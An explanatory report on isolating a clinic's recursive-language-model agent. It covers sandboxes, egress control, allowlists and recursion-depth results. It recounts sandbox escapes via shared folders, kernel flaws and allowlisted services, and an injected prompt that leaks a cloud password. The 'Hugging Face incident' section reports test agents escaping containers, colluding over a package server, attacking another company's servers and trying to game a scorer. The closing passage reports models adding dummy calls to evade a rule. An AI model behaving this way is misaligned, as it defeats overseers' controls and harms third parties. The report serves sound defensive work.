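A clinic that runs its own model has to use an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber tasks and about seven for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't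 tune their models for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

These estimates concern the best open-weight models, which the clinic probably can't run. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1,400 GB of memory, about 22 times what the two cards in Leipzig have. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on a single gaming card. It warned that the lag in real use might be longer because developers often tune small models for particular tests.

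A lag in months doesn't directly show how many patients would be missed. Finding a complaint in twenty letters is much simpler than planning the whole search, and small models are also worse at writing the recursive programs that a root model needs. Fischer and colleagues cite AstaBench, a 2025 benchmark of scientific work that includes coding and data analysis. The best open-weight agent scored 11.1%, against 53.0% for a system that sent each problem to one of five specialised agents. Some of that difference comes from the specialised agents, so open weights don't account for all of it.

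Small models also fail at the mechanics of using tools. On its first run in Leipzig, gpt-oss-20b scored 47% instead of 56% because the software that served the model had added stray markers to about 3% of the tool names, which garbled its calls, and the scoring program didn't recognise the format of its answers. A clinic that changes models should expect to find faults like these before it can judge the model itself.

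The clinic also has to consider that the open-weight models are less resistant to injection. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, so the choice of model matters.

### The case for a remote environment

An agent is dangerous partly because of what else is on its machine. A doctor's laptop holds saved passwords, a logged-in mail account, access keys for other systems and years of unrelated files. If an attacker uses a planted letter to take control of an agent running there, the agent may reach all of them. A remote environment set up for one task contains only the files and credentials put there, and its operator can delete it afterwards. A sandbox on the laptop reduces this difference in exposure, but researchers have found a weakness even in the one around Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for personal computers.

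The privacy of local processing also depends on who runs the machine. At a small clinic, one part-time administrator may look after the server, install updates late and have permission to read every letter. PCC gives no engineer such access. A clinic that moves from a well-run attested service to its own neglected server may expose its letters to more people.

This is a good argument against running the agent on a laptop, but a weaker one against local processing. Even with a clean remote environment, a hosted model under contract still receives every slice. The clinic can get most of that cleanliness from a separate machine in its own building that holds a copy of the letters and no other files or passwords. The Leipzig system is similar, since the agent never runs on its users' own computers. The clinic has to pay for the machine and find someone competent to maintain it. If it can't, an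 attested service is probably the safer choice.

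## Isolated execution

The model's code runs over all 40,000 letters, so the clinic has to decide what else that code may do. Unless something stops it, a program that can split letters into slices can also read a password file, start other programs or connect to the internet. A sandbox removes those abilities before the code runs, so the clinic doesn't have to work out whether a particular program came from a planted letter, a bug or a shortcut.

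When people have to approve each action as an alternative to isolation, they soon stop checking the requests carefully. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an account by the company's engineers, says that users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each as the number of requests grew. When Anthropic put its coding agent, Claude Code, in a sandbox and let it work freely there, permission requests fell by 84%.

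### What a sandbox has to restrict

A program can do arithmetic and rearrange text by itself. For almost anything else, such as opening a file or sending data, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The clinic's code needs very little from the kernel.

| Resource | What the clinic's code needs | What could happen without a limit |
|---|---|---|
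| Files | The letters, read-only, and an empty folder for results | It reads billing records or staff passwords |
| Processes | Its own | It stops the program that enforces the budget |
| System calls | A small, common set | It triggers a bug in a rarely used part of the kernel |
| Memory and time | A few gigabytes, and enough time for the leaf calls | It freezes the server for everyone |
| Credentials | None | It logs in to other systems as the agent |
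| Egress | One channel for sub-calls | It sends letters to an outside address |

An ordinary mistake can use up all the memory. The whole archive is only about 240 megabytes of text, but a loop that keeps a new copy of it for each of the 2,000 slices would need about 480 gigabytes.

Credentials are what operators most often leave within an agent's reach. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included, among routine steps, a request to send the employee's cloud password to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 trials. Defences in the model had nothing to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented the leak.

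The sandbox also has to be in place before any program opens an untrusted file. Outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run its own code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. A clinic would make the same mistake if it converted attachments to plain text on its main server and started the sandbox only for the model's code.

### Six mechanisms

Six isolation mechanisms are in common use. They differ mainly in how much the code shares with the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. A bug in any shared part can let the code escape. The table lists the mechanisms roughly from weakest to strongest isolation.

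| Mechanism | What the code shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered Python namespace | The process, with its memory, files and passwords | Almost none |
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel | Very little delay |
| Container | The kernel | Starting the container |
| User-space kernel | The kernel, through far fewer system calls | Slower system calls |
| WebAssembly | The program that runs the WebAssembly code | Slower calculation, fewer usable packages |
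| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor | About an eighth of a second to start |

In Python, a namespace is the table of names that a piece of code can use. The host program can run generated code with a reduced table that leaves out, for example, the function for opening files. This catches accidents, but it isn't a security boundary, because the function stays in the memory of the same process. Python lets code examine almost any object and follow its links to others, so an attacker's code can often still reach the function.

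The kernel can't protect the host program from generated code running in the same process, because it gives the whole process one set of rights. The generated code can potentially read anything the host program can, including its password for a model provider. If the host program counts sub-calls in that process, the generated code could also reset the count and exceed the budget.

The kernel enforces operating-system restrictions. Linux namespaces, which are unrelated to Python namespaces, give a process its own view of the files, the other processes and the network. If that view contains no network connection, the process can't send data over the network. Seccomp filters system calls by type, but not by the file they refer to. Landlock adds file restrictions by confining a program to particular folders, and a program can apply it to itself without administrator rights. Seatbelt provides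 similar restrictions on Apple's computers.

Claude Code uses Seatbelt for isolation on a Mac. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a tool based on namespaces. Anthropic has published the software. By default, the agent can read files, but it can write only in its working folder and cannot make network connections. A clinic would have to tighten read access, since its main worry is what the code can read.

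A container combines namespaces with its own set of system files and limits on memory and processor time. It starts quickly, but every container on a machine uses the same kernel. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) says containers don't isolate customers from one another strongly enough for Amazon's own code-running service. E2B, which sells sandboxes and so has an interest in the comparison, points to a 2026 Linux kernel flaw and tells customers of container services to ask whether one tenant could have written to another's cached files before the patch. It also recommends blocking the affected feature, which almost no legitimate program uses, with seccomp. Allowing only a short list of system calls can therefore protect a server against some flaws that nobody has found yet.

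gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the real one. This user-space kernel is an ordinary program that intercepts the code's system calls and handles most of them itself, so fewer kernel bugs are within the code's reach. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, but the clinic's code mostly splits and joins text in memory and would lose little. Anthropic runs code from its chat service in gVisor containers on its own servers and discards the files after each session.

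WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browsers and other host programs can run. The code gets its own block of memory and starts with no access to files or the network. It can call only the functions that the host program provides, so the clinic could supply one for reading a slice and another for starting a leaf call. The isolation can fail if the program that runs the code has bugs or if a supplied function does too much. Python runs in WebAssembly, but many of its packages contain compiled parts that developers have to adapt first.

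A virtual machine has its own kernel. The hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer among virtual machines, separates that kernel from the host, so an attacker who takes over the kernel still has to break the hypervisor to reach the host. Ordinary virtual machines are slow to start, so Amazon built Firecracker, which Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) present in *Firecracker* as lightweight virtualization for short-lived cloud programs. It leaves out nearly all the simulated hardware. AWS lists the remaining devices as a network device, a disk and a one-button keyboard, and gives a start-up time under 125 milliseconds on one of its large servers. Container Journal's *AWS Adds MicroVMs for Containers and Serverless Computing Frameworks* reports a memory overhead of a little more than 5 MiB per machine.

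These overheads hardly matter to the clinic. The leaf calls are model calls that run no code, so each question needs only one sandbox, which adds an eighth of a second to three hours of reading. Even starting a separate virtual machine for each of the 2,000 slices, one after another, would add only about four minutes. Firecracker doesn't support graphics cards, so the model has to run outside it, which the clinic would want anyway.

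Operators can stack these mechanisms. Vercel, a hosting company that rents out sandboxes, uses Linux namespaces inside a Firecracker virtual machine but treats only the virtual machine as the security boundary. It pays up to $50,000 for a serious escape, but nothing for one that leaves the namespaces and stays inside the virtual machine.

### Shared folders and Claude Cowork

A virtual machine's isolation depends on which host folders it shares. Claude Cowork originally ran entirely inside a full virtual machine on the user's computer. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't explain the problem, so Anthropic moved the agent outside and left only its code execution inside. By Anthropic's account, the virtual machine had access to only two folders on the host: the one the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder.

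In July 2026 the security company Accomplish AI showed that the agent in Claude Cowork could escape its local virtual machine and reach the rest of a Mac. It did this by combining a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel with a shared folder that exposed far more than the user had selected. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix. The next version ran code in the cloud by default, but users who choose to run it locally remain exposed unless they tighten the settings.

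Anthropic had also rejected an earlier report, about Cowork on Windows. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), its reason was that the attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer. That objection is fair if the worry is a stranger on the internet, but it is weaker for a clinic, where several programs and people may share a machine.

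Moving execution to the cloud blocks access to the Mac's files, but it also sends the letters off-site. A clinic that wants both isolation and local processing should keep the virtual machine, share only the archive as a read-only folder, and add one small writable folder for results.

Strong isolation prevents security software on the host from monitoring what the agent does inside the virtual machine, which clinics may not expect. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

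### What the public RLM software uses

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, who proposed recursive language models, also publish software for running them. Its documentation, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* (2026), lists seven environments for running the model's code.

| Environment | Where the code runs |
|---|---|
| `local` (default) | In the host program's own process, with a filtered namespace |
| `ipython` | In the same process by default, or in a separate one |
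| `docker` | In a container |
| `modal`, `prime`, `daytona`, `e2b` | In sandboxes on a cloud company's machines |

The default is therefore the weakest of the six mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues call it generally safe but say it "should not be used for production settings", and they warn about running code in the host process when malicious users can influence the prompts or tool calls. The clinic's letters come from outside, so the warning applies here. A separate `ipython` process keeps the code out of the host program's memory and enforces a hard time limit on each piece of code. Without further restrictions, though, the code still runs as the same user, with the same access to files and the network.

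The documentation reserves the label "isolated" for the cloud sandboxes, but using one would send the clinic's letters to another company. Docker is the strongest built-in option that can run on the clinic's own machines, but it shares the host's kernel. The clinic could run the entire program, including Docker, inside a virtual machine on its own server, or write its own execution environment, which the software permits. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for small local models, with a code executor that can use Docker, a separate process or Firecracker.

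In the container and cloud environments, code that starts a sub-call sends a request to the host program, which contacts the model. The password for the model provider can therefore stay on the host, but this design requires every RLM sandbox to have at least one open channel to the host.

### Network access

None of the six mechanisms stops code with a network connection from sending out data it is allowed to read. An attacker who plants a letter could get the code to upload the diagnoses without defeating the hypervisor. Tuttle (2026) writes in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, an article for Vercel, that "isolation without egress control contains the process, not its consequences." He is describing a product his company sells, but the point holds for any sandbox.

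The safest arrangement is to give the code no network access. The block has to include DNS, which translates domain names into numeric addresses, because a program can leak data by hiding it in the names it looks up. Vercel offers a mode that blocks all outgoing traffic, including DNS, but it allows unrestricted internet access by default. The clinic's code doesn't need a network because it can pass its sub-calls to the host program through a local channel.

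Many other agents need a connection, perhaps to install software or query a database. Their operators can use an allowlist, which permits named destinations and blocks the rest. The list can change during a run. An operator might let the sandbox download packages while trusted code sets it up, then remove that access before any generated code starts. Tuttle describes several ways allowlists have failed, including software that treated an empty list as "allow everything" and two components that parsed the same address differently.

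A broker is a program outside the sandbox that adds control over credentials. It receives the code's request, attaches the password and forwards the request to the service. The code never holds the password, so it can't copy it to an attacker for use after the run. The operator can also limit the broker to certain operations, such as submitting a result but not reading other people's results. Within those limits, the code can still do anything the password allows while it runs. If the broker lets the clinic's agent search every letter, a planted instruction can still make the agent search for the wrong ones.

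### Why each allowed service adds its own reach

Sandboxed code may be able to use the capabilities of a service on its allowlist, as well as send data to it. Operators usually think about the data when they add a service. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that an allowlist gives a program the reach of any destination it can take over. If the sandbox can contact a package server and the package server can contact the whole internet, only the package server's own security keeps the sandbox offline.

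Code can sometimes send data out through an allowed service without taking the service over. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. A researcher showed that a planted file could supply the key to an attacker's account there, and Claude then uploaded the user's files to that account. The filter had checked the destination but not whose account would receive the files. Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's own credential, and it describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", a permission to do everything the destination offers.

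Checking the account isn't enough either, because an approved server may contact others. In October 2026 the security start-up AIR reported that code in Vercel's sandbox could cause an approved server to pass data to an unapproved one. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Vercel told AIR it needed time to find a fix, and that AIR knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

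GitLab recommends that operators limit this reach in four ways: block every function of the service that the code doesn't need, restrict where the service itself can connect, monitor it for unusual traffic, and secure it as if it were exposed to the open internet. All four measures would have helped in the most serious case so far.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment through a service they were allowed to use and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure the models' full ability.

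Each agent worked in its own container. For these tests the containers were supposed to have no internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory used an internet connection to fetch packages.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they used Artifactory as a message board and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

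*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), by the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The investigation attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

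The agents found Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet and used them together with flaws in the company's systems. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents later also broke out of a container at OpenAI, using a publicly known kernel flaw, and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

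METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to calculate every flag, but they believed the scorer would reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

OpenAI stopped the test, removed Artifactory from this environment and initially cut off all outgoing traffic. It now requires virtual machines for risky code, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the surrounding cluster. It has also extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. In hindsight, OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR's investigation didn't cover the safeguards.

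Unlike the agents in OpenAI's test, the clinic's agent has no instructions to attack anything, and a commercial model comes with protections that OpenAI had removed for the test. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's surrounding program and instructions. The clinic can still accidentally give its agent an impossible task, such as a question about a drug that no letter mentions.

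### Bad practice or a weakening boundary

Ordinary good practice would arguably have prevented these events. OpenAI gave many agents the same Artifactory password, which the agents used to set up their first message board. Staff saw agents using the board and reaching the internet in late May. An alert on 27 June led responders to the test, and they decided not to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Anthropic likewise says that the standard parts of its sandboxes have been dependable, while the filter it wrote itself failed.

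The other reading is that the same boundary weakens as models improve. After Artifactory failed in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared password from new work and blocked the known route to administrator rights. Within two days of the rebuilt server coming online, agents had found another way to the internet. Nobody had published these flaws. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that the notes for a later Artifactory release credit OpenAI with eight separate vulnerabilities. Installing patches is good practice, but no patch exists for an unknown flaw. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

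Running more agents also makes an escape more likely. If each agent has a chance *p* of finding a way out, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand and *n* is 1,200, this is about 70%. One escape would normally affect only one run, but these agents could tell the others. OpenAI had meant the limits on communication and internet access to be separate protections, but both depended on Artifactory, so a single service undid both.

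Standard components can also have flaws. The Cowork escape and the one at OpenAI on 19 July both relied on flaws in the Linux kernel. Installing updates promptly would have stopped the agents at OpenAI, because that flaw was already public, but it leaves the clinic dependent on an administrator who installs each update before a model can exploit the flaw it fixes.

The second reading therefore seems right about any boundary that depends on complicated software having no flaws, and the first is right that operators can often do without that software. The clinic can install its packages in advance, so that the agent has no package server to exploit. It can also use a virtual machine with no network, keep every password outside it, and leave open only the local channel for sub-calls. The program at the other end of that channel still needs the care that GitLab recommends, because it is the only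 service the code can attack. Not allowing general code would reduce the exposure further, because the model could then send that program only a few fixed kinds of request.

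## Recursive calls: how they work and what they gain

The clinic leaves that one channel open because its agent can't read every letter without sub-calls. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes how a root model can start sub-calls from its own code. The 2026 revision adds results for up to three levels of calls.

### The algorithm

A recursive language model (RLM) takes in text and returns text, like an ordinary language model. Internally, the program around the model runs a loop.

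1. The program starts a REPL and stores the whole input in it as a variable. It also adds a function that starts a sub-call.
2. The root model receives the question and a short description of the input, such as its length, its first few lines and how to read parts of it. The description stays the same size however long the input is.
3. The root model writes some code, either to look at parts of the input or to start sub-calls on them.
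4. The REPL runs the code and keeps the results, including the answers of sub-calls, in variables. If the code prints anything, the program adds only a shortened version to the root model's context.
5. The root model continues writing code until it stores a value in a variable called `Final`. The program returns that value as the answer.

The shortening in step 4 stops the root model from filling its own context window with letters. If the window holds *K* tokens and each round adds at most *c*, the root model gets at most *K*/*c* rounds. A window of 272,000 tokens, like GPT-5's, would allow 136 rounds of 2,000 tokens. The algorithm doesn't limit how many sub-calls the code can start in one round.

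The `Final` variable lets the answer be longer than the model could write in one reply, because code can assemble it from stored pieces. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the answer was a list of more than 10,000 pairs.

Recursion depth is the maximum number of sub-call levels the program allows. At depth 0, the root model has the REPL but can't start calls. At depth 1, it can start leaf calls. At depth 2, a sub-call can have its own REPL and start leaf calls. The clinic's root model could then hand each year's letters to a separate sub-call and let it choose its own slices.

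### Retrieval, summarising and delegation

Several older kinds of agent also search long texts, but each is limited by its context window. A retrieval agent finds relevant passages and reads them in its own context. This works when a few passages contain the answer, but when every letter matters, the window fills up long before the agent has finished.

Other agents read the text in order and replace what they have read with a summary whenever the context window is full. This approach assumes that some early details are safe to forget. At the clinic, a summary might omit a routine drug change in March before the agent reads about the rash in June.

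An agent can also delegate work by writing out each sub-task in words, but covering the clinic's 2,000 slices this way would take 2,000 separately written requests. An RLM does the same with a loop a few lines long. Its code can even start one call for every pair of slices, or about two million calls. Zhang and colleagues consider this ability to make calls from code perhaps the most important difference from other designs.

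The Minions protocol also uses code to generate many small jobs, but the replies go into the hosted model's context. In an RLM the replies can stay in variables, so the root model doesn't have to read them all.

### Tests at four depths

Zhang and colleagues tested two root models on four tasks: GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini answering its sub-calls, and Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model with 480 billion parameters.

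- CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about collections of program code, from 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens long. Each answer depends on a few files.
- BrowseComp+ has 150 questions, each of which requires facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. The documents total 6 to 11 million tokens.
- OOLONG has 50 questions about long lists of trivia questions, 131,000 tokens in all. To answer, the system has to classify nearly every line by its meaning and count the results.
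- OOLONG-Pairs has 20 queries over 32,000 tokens. Each asks for every pair of users whose lines meet some condition, and the score falls for both missing and wrong pairs.

Scores are percentages. "Alone" means the model received the text directly. This sometimes failed on CodeQA and always failed on BrowseComp+ because the text was too long.

| Task | Root model | Alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
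|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | GPT-5 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| CodeQA | Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| BrowseComp+ | GPT-5 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| BrowseComp+ | Qwen3-Coder | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
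| OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

When the answer is in a few places, most of the gain comes from storing the text as a variable. GPT-5 reached 88% on BrowseComp+ without any sub-calls. In one run at depth 1 on 8.3 million tokens, it searched for likely keywords, found a promising document, and used one sub-call to read it and two more to check the answer. The run cost eight cents. The same method would not work for the doctor, because no set of keywords would find every side effect.

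OOLONG is closer to the doctor's question, since the system has to understand every line. At depth 0, where code can't make sub-calls, GPT-5 scored lower than it did alone because the code could only classify lines by their keywords. Adding leaf calls raised its score from 36% to 56%, and further levels added little.

The benefit from recursion depth is clearest on OOLONG-Pairs, where GPT-5's score rises at every level, from 43.9% to 76.0%. The text would fit easily in GPT-5's context window, so the extra levels must do something other than make room, perhaps by splitting the work into simpler steps. However, the benchmark has only 20 queries, so each one is worth five percentage points.

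### Why depth hurt Qwen3-Coder

Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48% at depth 1 to 26% at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to syntax errors, which stop code from running. Qwen3-Coder made many more of them than GPT-5, even in runs that ended with a correct answer. Only the root model writes code at depth 1, but at depth 2 the sub-calls do too, so each of them can fail and return a useless result to the root model. If the clinic's root model divided the archive among 20 sub-calls and one failed unnoticed, the answer would leave out 2,000 letters.

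This explanation doesn't fit every result. On BrowseComp+, Qwen3-Coder rose from 44.7% at depth 1 to 68.0% at depth 2. This gain is large enough to keep the model's average over the four tasks nearly stable, at 43.2% at depth 0 and 41.5% at depth 3. One possible reason is that a BrowseComp+ run can still succeed after some sub-calls fail, as long as another finds the right document, while on OOLONG every failure distorts the count.

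Qwen3-Coder also had failures unrelated to syntax. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, which cost $1.12, it built the list of pairs in the first round and stored it in a variable. It then tried to return the list, but the program didn't accept the attempt. The model repeated the classification five times with new sub-calls and finally wrote out a wrong answer instead of returning the stored list.

In another run, the model had to say which of two categories was more common among 3,182 lines. Although it was told not to estimate, its final code classified only 1,000 of them. The answer happened to be right, but if a doctor had asked for a list of patients, the same shortcut would have left out about two thirds of them.

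### The spread of costs

The median RLM run cost less than the median run of the model alone, but the average was higher because a few runs went on far longer than the rest. At depth 2, GPT-5 on OOLONG cost an average of $1.10 per question, with a standard deviation of $3.25. A cost can't be negative, so a spread that wide means some runs cost many times the average.

Deeper recursion didn't reliably cost more. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 averaged 69 cents per query at depth 0, where it had no cheaper model to delegate to, 33 cents at depths 1 and 2, and 39 cents at depth 3.

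The choice of root model matters at least as much. For a single simple question, GPT-5 typically started about ten sub-calls, while Qwen3-Coder started hundreds or thousands. Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions to limit the number. They leave the problem of rapidly growing sub-call costs to future work, and suggest a time limit for the slowest runs, whose sub-calls ran one after another.

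### A second team's results

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee et al., Apple, 2026) repeated three of the tasks with the same two models at depths 0 and 1. The table shows how many points sub-calls added or removed in each study.

| Task | GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5, Alizadeh and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, Alizadeh and colleagues |
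|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| BrowseComp+ | +3.3 | −3.7 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 | +4.5 | +6.6 |

On CodeQA, the two teams got opposite results for both models. With only 50 questions, a difference of several points could be due to chance, as could most of the differences between depths in Zhang and colleagues' table. OOLONG is the only task on which both teams found that sub-calls helped both models.

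Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of RLMs comes from letting code handle the text, rather than from recursion. They tested an alternative that runs eight programs in parallel, keeps those that agree on the most common answer, and chooses among them by the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. Without any sub-calls, GPT-5 scored 60.7% on OOLONG this way, compared with 53.0% for their ordinary RLM at depth 1, but the alternative had eight attempts and the RLM had one. Adding sub-calls to the alternative raised its score to 65.5%. The method would be hard to use for the doctor's question, because eight long lists of patients will rarely match exactly.

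The teams also disagree about shorter texts. Zhang and colleagues found that an RLM with GPT-5 consistently beat GPT-5 alone on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens. Alizadeh and colleagues, who used a wider range of tasks, found that RLMs often did worse than the model alone on texts shorter than 131,000 tokens. They also found recursion more useful for program code and structured data than for conversations and ordinary documents.

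### Wang's reproduction

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested depths 1 and 2 with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One task was simple retrieval, finding a number hidden in unrelated text. The other was OOLONG, with texts of up to about 65,000 tokens.

| Task | Model | Alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
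| Simple retrieval | Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds on simple retrieval when the model ran on its own, 89.3 seconds at recursion depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. It used slightly fewer tokens at depth 2 than at depth 1, so the extra time didn't come from reading more text. Wang attributes the extra time to sub-calls that ran one after another and kept checking answers the model already had.

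Wang ran each condition once, on 20 samples, so DeepSeek's retrieval scores represent 20, 17 and 14 correct answers, and the difference between 17 and 14 could easily be chance. The most impressive gain, DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 42.1% on OOLONG, doesn't show that recursion improved its reading. On its own, DeepSeek had found the answers but scored 0% because it wrote long explanations instead of the short answer the scoring program required.

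Wang describes three ways in which runs failed:

- The model lost track of the text. Asked for the "magic numbers" in a passage, DeepSeek at depth 2 listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics. The question was oddly worded and may have invited the mistake.
- The model returned the wrong kind of output. Kimi K2 found a count of five but returned the line of Python that would print it.
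- The model kept checking its work. DeepSeek spent more than 12 minutes on one OOLONG question at depth 2, writing out every step of its reasoning.

Some of these failures can occur without deep recursion. Kimi K2 returned raw code at depth 1, and Qwen3-Coder's failed run at depth 1 combined endless checking with the wrong final output. Better rules for ending a run could prevent some of these failures at any depth. Losing the text is more dangerous for the clinic, because the doctor might receive a plausible list of a drug's known side effects drawn from the model's training rather than the letters. Requiring a letter number for every entry would expose this error.

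### When to recurse, and how deep

The results conflict less once we consider what each model could do without the RLM. Wang's texts were short enough for the models to read in one call, and Kimi K2 already did well on them, so the RLM mostly added ways to fail. Zhang and colleagues' largest gains came on texts that were too long for one call or had too much relevant detail for the model to process at once. The clinic's archive has both problems, so the clinic cannot give all of it to one call.

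Depth 1 is therefore well supported for the doctor's question. The evidence for depth 2 or more is weaker. The extra depth helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs and Qwen3-Coder on BrowseComp+, but it hurt Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA and OOLONG and did not improve results in any of Wang's tests. The clinic would need it only if a sub-task required its own planning, such as reconstructing one patient's history from hundreds of documents. Even then, the clinic should choose a root model that rarely makes coding mistakes.

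*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows how quickly errors can build up. If each call needs correct answers from all *b* of its sub-calls and combines them correctly with probability *ρ*, its reliability at depth *d* is *r*(*d*) = *ρ* · *r*(*d* − 1)^*b*, where *r*(0) is the reliability of a leaf call. With 20 sub-calls per call, leaf calls that are right 99% of the time and perfect combining, reliability falls to 82% with one level of sub-calls and to 2% with two.

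The formula is too pessimistic for the clinic's list, where one wrong leaf call spoils only a few entries. It fits a count better. *Odds Law* also proves that recursion can stay reliable at any depth if the system can check the answer at each level, with modest overhead.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a similar result for computer-checked proofs. Recursion without enough repair of failed attempts used more model calls than a simpler version and solved fewer problems. A larger budget improved the results but used the most resources. A version that concentrated on repairing failures solved 17 of 26 problems with fewer calls. Proofs suit this approach because a program can check with certainty whether one is correct. The clinic has no such program for side effects, but it could make each leaf call quote the relevant sentence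 and use code to confirm that the sentence is in the letter. This would catch invented complaints but not missed ones.

Deep recursion has an advantage in theory. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model whose recursion depth can grow with the problem can solve many more kinds of problem than one that summarises as it goes, but that a model with a fixed depth can solve no more. The fixed-depth theorem assumes a context at least as long as the input, so it doesn't apply to an archive 60 times the size of the window. The results also concern what a suitable model could compute, which may be far from what current models do reliably.

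### Newer models that avoid sub-calls

All these comparisons of depth use models from 2025. Stronger models may not use the depth they have. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes running the public RLM software with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, on reasoning problems. The models often solved the problem in Python instead of dividing it among sub-calls. When the researchers rejected any code that didn't call a model, the models added dummy calls and went on solving the problem themselves. The researchers then restricted what the code could do, but on one set of problems Opus 4.8 kept trying to calculate the answer.

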